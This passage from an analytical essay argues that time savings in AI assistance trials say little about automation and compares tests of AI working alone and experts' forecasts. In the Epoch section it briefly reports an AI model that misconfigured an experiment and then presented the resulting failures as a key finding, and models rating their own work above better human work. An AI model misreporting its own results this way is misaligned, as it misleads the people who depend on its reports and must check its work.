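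American data don't yet settle the dispute. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, sees the beginnings of a gain but calls the signs debatable and not large. A gain of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to detect in such data even after a decade, so the data could never directly confirm Acemoglu's forecast. They could refute it if growth rose by a point or more for several years and economists could rule out other causes.

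## What assistance trials say about automation

Most trials of AI at work study assistance, in which AI helps a person who remains responsible for the task, rather than automation, in which AI does the task without that person. Many people still treat these trials as evidence about automation, and reach opposite conclusions depending on which trials they have in mind.

### Two arguments with one premise

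People who think automation is near often argue from large gains:

1. AI makes people much faster at some tasks. Law students with GPT-4, for example, drafted a contract in 32% less time.
2. The more AI speeds a person up, the more of the task it can do alone.
3. AI can therefore already do much of the task alone.
4. Models are improving quickly, so AI will soon do the rest.

People who think automation is far off argue from small gains or slowdowns:

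1. AI barely speeds people up at other tasks, and it slowed down the experienced developers in METR's first trial.
2. The more AI speeds a person up, the more of the task it can do alone.
3. AI can therefore do little of these tasks alone.
4. What remains is harder, so automation is many years away.

Step 2 is the same in both arguments, and neither works without it, because a trial of assistance doesn't observe AI working alone. Some simple algebra shows why the step is unreliable. Suppose AI does a share p of the work in a task, counted in the time a person would have needed for it. The person still has to brief the AI, read what it produces and repair its mistakes. Let c be that time, as a fraction of the time the AI's share would have taken by hand. The time saving is then

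s = p(1 − c)

A trial measures s, but both arguments are about p. The table shows three invented tasks on which a trial would find the same saving.

| Share of the work AI does (p) | Briefing, checking and repair (c) | Time saving (s) | Saving if c fell to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 100% |

In the bottom row, AI already does the whole task, and automation only requires output good enough that nobody has to check it. In the top row, AI can't do most of the task.

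AI slows people down when supervising and fixing its work takes longer than doing that work themselves (c above 100%). The 19% slowdown that METR measured would result if AI did half of the work and the developers spent 83 minutes supervising and fixing each hour's worth. It would also result if AI did a tenth of the work and they spent almost three hours on each hour's worth.

In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, ChatGPT did nearly all of the writing, but people saved only 40% of their time. They presumably spent the remaining time reading the assignment, writing a prompt and reading the answer. The 40% saving therefore understates what ChatGPT could do alone by a factor of more than two.

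The premise is more likely to hold when comparing two models on the same task. If similar people save more time with the newer model, either p has risen or c has fallen, and either change brings automation closer. METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 provides this kind of evidence, although the results of its task were unusually easy to check.

### Fast work that someone has to check

Suppose a research memo takes a lawyer four hours. With AI, the lawyer spends ten minutes on the request and two and a half hours checking the draft, a saving of 33%. A better model then cuts the share of drafts with a serious error from 10% to 2%. The lawyer can't tell which drafts are bad, so checking takes as long as before and the saving stays at 33%. If errors become rare enough for the firm to stop checking, the saving jumps to 96%. A series of trials could therefore show no increase in time saved for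 years, until the task is automated.

Assistance can also raise productivity greatly without automating the whole task. If AI prepares a routine court filing so well that a lawyer needs six minutes instead of an hour to read and sign it, output per hour rises tenfold. AI still completes no filings alone, because the court requires a lawyer's signature, and further progress in AI would not change that. If the number of filings stays the same, the firm needs only a tenth of the hours, so assistance can threaten jobs even when AI cannot do the whole task.

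How much people check AI's work depends on the stakes as well as on the model. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 249,834 conversations with Claude from the spring of 2026. A person led the work in 72% of them, and AI acted mostly alone in 18.2%. That second share was much higher for making slide decks (58.7%) and converting documents (53.3%), where mistakes are easy to catch. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the least consequential tasks and 13% of those about the most consequential, and the average conversation length rose from 6.5 turns to 12.4.

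On the same model, a trial with important work would tend to find a smaller saving than one with trivial work. The conversations don't show how much AI could have done if people had let it. They also come only from the Claude website, not from the company's agents, which do more by themselves. The classification is rough too, since the researchers checked each category against only ten conversations before testing it on a larger set.

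### AI alone against AI with a person

Assistance trials measure how much AI helps people by comparing those who work with it to those who work without it. Forecasting automation also requires a third group, in which AI works alone, to measure how much the person contributes. Few workplace trials have included such a group, but experiments on decision-making often do.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of these experiments in a meta-analysis, which Margondai and colleagues summarize. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. When the person was stronger than the AI, the combination did better than the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

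Most of these experiments used simple classification software from before today's language models, and their results varied so much that the average describes few of them well. Part of the 0.23 may also be an artifact of the comparison. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any one experiment, and the combination is then compared with that higher score.

Goh and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with a language model. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and physicians without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points above the physicians using it. If the trial had included only the two groups of physicians, it would have supported the argument from small gains, and a reader could have concluded that GPT-4 was not very good at diagnosis.

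People can lose the benefit of AI assistance by trusting it at the wrong times. In one radiology study that Margondai and colleagues cite, readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. In another, radiologists gained nothing on average from AI predictions because they gave them too little weight. Recruiters who worked with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters whose AI the researchers had deliberately made imperfect. If a better model can make its users perform worse, a disappointing assistance trial can't show that the model is weak.

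Newer results are similar. In Merali's later experiment, the strongest models scored higher alone than the people who used them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that their diagnostic system solved at least 80% of 304 very hard published cases, while 21 physicians who were not allowed to search the internet or ask colleagues solved 20%. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI gave the physicians reference materials. They got 36% of the very hard cases right and the AI got 83%. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians got 47% right and the AI got 80%.

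These scores show that AI is better at the exercise, but that is still some way from automating a physician's job. In Microsoft's study, the AI had to ask questions and order tests, which is harder than reading a finished summary. But the cases were simulated, so the AI didn't have to deal with patients who forgot symptoms or needed a physical examination.

### Tests of AI working alone

Four recent tests measure AI's unassisted work more directly than any assistance trial does. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI helped create, uses real freelance projects. OpenAI's GDPval has models produce documents and other deliverables for tasks designed by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work. An MIT study, reported by Fortune (2026), graded AI output without edits.

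| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (240 projects) | Evaluators judge the work at least as good as a professional's | 2.5% of projects in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 |
| GDPval (1,320 tasks in 44 occupations) | Professionals rate the work as good as or better than an expert's, without knowing whose it is | Just under half of tasks in 2025 |
| MIT study | At least 7 on a scale from 1 to 9, meaning usable without edits | About 65% of tasks in late 2025 |
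| Epoch AI's own work | The work meets everything Epoch would expect of an employee | No task in November 2026 |

The tests disagree partly because their passing marks differ. In the MIT study, the AI's work was good enough to use on about 65% of the tasks. In Epoch's October 2026 test, the leading models met an average of 65% of the items Epoch would grade an employee on, but Hong and colleagues write that any of the results would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it.

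Fortune also reported that AI's chance of reaching a 9, or "superior" quality, in the MIT study never exceeded 50%, and concluded that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at complicated jobs. That doesn't follow, because employers pay for plenty of work that is not superior. The study would need to score people's work on the same tasks to show how often people reach a 9.

#### Freelance projects

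When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent, Manus, completed six small projects and earned $1,720, an average of about $290 each. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing files or empty folders. Agents could pass some of those projects by reliably handing in a complete set of files, without any better judgment, which may explain part of the rapid progress since.

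In results that accompanied *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its newest models, Fable 5.2 scored about 42% on the index, and two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The index doesn't account for the work of checking which projects succeeded. If six in ten deliveries are not good enough, the client has to inspect all ten. The index also gives no credit for an incomplete project that a person could finish in an hour, so it understates how useful an agent is to a freelancer.

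#### Professional deliverables

GDPval covers the widest range of occupations, but professionals wrote each task out in full, so the models did not have to decide what to produce. According to Margondai and colleagues, the graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent. Claims that models do such tasks a hundred times faster and cheaper count only the time and cost of running the model, and leave out the time people spend specifying and checking the work. Performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 models, so graders would very probably rate current models' work as good as or better than the professionals' on more than half of the tasks.

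Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields in which advanced models are most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and omits government and real estate. That is a sensible way to follow the best models, but GDPval's choice is better for forecasting the automation of work in general, because a test restricted to the most promising fields would make automation look closer than it is. For both purposes, it matters that, as the paper points out, many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best model, so AI may be able to do such a task for years before an employer pays for it.

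#### One organization's own work

Epoch's test is the closest to an ordinary job. In the October version, six models each got 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee, and got one attempt with no human help. The models did best on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worst where they had to judge what mattered.

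In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the conclusions would have believed this, so an employer would still need to check the setup.

Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor, but not an employee, at analyzing a data center. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people, so having one model review another's work would not solve the problem of checking.

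However, Epoch's result makes automation look further away than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always find that AI falls short. The score also reflects the high standards of a small research organization. A company that needs only a passable monthly report may already be able to automate it.

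Epoch AI argued in an earlier article that testing AI on the tasks people regularly do is an underused way to follow its effect on jobs. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, found that AI failed every one of his own tasks that he gave it. Evidence about automation would be much better if many employers ran such tests repeatedly and kept the tasks that AI passes.

#### Longer tasks and whole jobs

How well AI compares with people also depends on how long the work takes. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports that on a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 50% reliability. Until 2025, that length had doubled about every seven months. But an employer who doesn't want to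 check the work needs far more than 50% reliability, and one analysis of METR's data found that the task length at 80% reliability is only about a quarter as long.

A job also includes more than the tasks in any of these tests. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

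### Forecasts and their record

Forecasters have to turn such evidence into dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events.

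These dates are later than the same people would probably give for the automation of most office work. The question covers every occupation, so the date is when AI overtakes professionals in the last one. If AI overtook professionals at an even rate across occupations between 2030 and 2050, it would be ahead in half of the occupations by 2040, but the answer would still be 2050. The 90th percentile is also a higher standard than an employer needs, since half of all professionals are below the median. Finally, the panel answered in April and May 2026, before the score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 16% to 41%.

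The panel has generally underestimated how fast AI would progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with events. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, includes his own mistakes. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but it did so in less than two years.

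Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI researchers did better, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also notes that most people correctly forecast that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Scoring forecasts early exaggerates how much they underestimated progress. In 2026, a forecast that something will happen in 2054 can already be proved wrong if it has happened early, but a forecast of 2030 for something that will happen in 2040 can't be proved wrong for another four years. Forecasts for dates that have already passed are a fairer test, and they also tended to underestimate progress, though by less. For example, most forecasters expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

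*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating programming and then AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that figure to 75%.

#### Dates drawn from assistance

The same group now forecasts automation directly from the gain from assistance. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code. They previously extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length corresponds to that point. They now prefer to estimate how many times as fast AI makes the engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate the result based on how quickly it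 doubles.

Extrapolating productivity gains to a date for automation is reasonable if AI's work needs no checking. When AI does a share p of the work, engineers then become 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Their gain is that figure minus one, or p/(1 − p), which is the ratio of the work AI does to the work people do. Such a ratio could plausibly keep doubling. But if checking takes a quarter of the time the work would have taken by hand, engineers can never become more than four times as fast, even when AI writes all of the code. The measured gain would then level off just before automation, and the extrapolated date would be too late. The date could also be too early, because estimates of the gain often come from engineers who overrate it.

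In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines for automated researchers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that a company would prefer automated researchers to the world's best human ones before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

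METR estimated overall progress instead of the time saved on tasks, which avoids some of the errors in workers' own reports. But METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone is speeding up progress by 1.2 to 2.4 times. The low end is compatible with Google DeepMind's report in October of no significant speed-up, and the high end would be a dramatic change. A single estimate this uncertain justifies moving a date, though moving it by more than a year is a lot.

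### Which evidence should move a date

A trial result is strong evidence that automation is near only if it is much more likely when automation is near than when it is far. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to automate routine contract drafting before or after 2030. A trial then finds that lawyers with AI draft contracts 30% faster. Because a speedup like that can arise in many ways, it might have a 50% chance if automation is near and a 40% chance if it is far. The forecaster should then raise the probability of automation before 2030 from 50% to 56%. Now suppose instead that partners accept 90% of the contracts that AI drafts alone, without knowing who wrote them. If that result has a 60% chance when automation is near and a 10% chance when it is far, the probability should rise to 86%. These chances are invented, but no reasonable choice would make the first result stronger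 evidence than the second.

The table applies this to the kinds of evidence a forecaster is likely to see.

| Evidence about a task | Date for AI being able to do it alone | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| One assistance trial with a large gain | Earlier | Very small |
| One assistance trial with a small gain or a slowdown | Later | Very small |
| A newer model saves people much more time than the last one did | Earlier | Moderate |
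| AI alone beats people who use the same AI | Earlier | Large |
| AI alone meets an employer's standard on ordinary tasks | Earlier | Large |
| The best models fail that standard once | Later | Small |
| Scores stop rising for several generations of models | Later | Large |
| No change in pay, hours or GDP | Unchanged | None, but economic effects should move later |

The speed of progress on a direct test is the best guide to how far to move a forecast date for automation. Someone who in October 2025 expected the Remote Labor Index score to double every year from 2.5% would have expected it to reach 40%, after four doublings, in late 2029. The score took about 13 months to get there. That person should cut their estimate of the remaining time to roughly a quarter for self-contained projects of this kind, and cut it much less for jobs that depend on meetings, clients or physical work.

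Todd points out that when progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Near the top of a scale, the ratio of successes to failures is more useful than the percentage. On the Remote Labor Index, that ratio rose from 1 success per 39 failures to about 7 per 10 over the 13 months. If it kept growing at that rate, the best agent would pass 90% of the projects around September 2027 and 99% in mid-2028. This projection rests on only two scores, and the last projects may be much harder than the rest. But anyone who forecasts a much later date for this kind of work should be able to explain what will slow the trend.

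AI may also be able to do a task alone years before employers let it, because of price, liability, and rules such as those requiring a lawyer's signature. Forecasters have mostly expected AI to gain such abilities later than it did, but they were right that large economic effects would not come quickly. The most useful evidence of when employers let AI work alone would be the share of AI output they use without anyone reading it first. Few employers seem to record this share, though it would be easier to measure than the time each worker saves.
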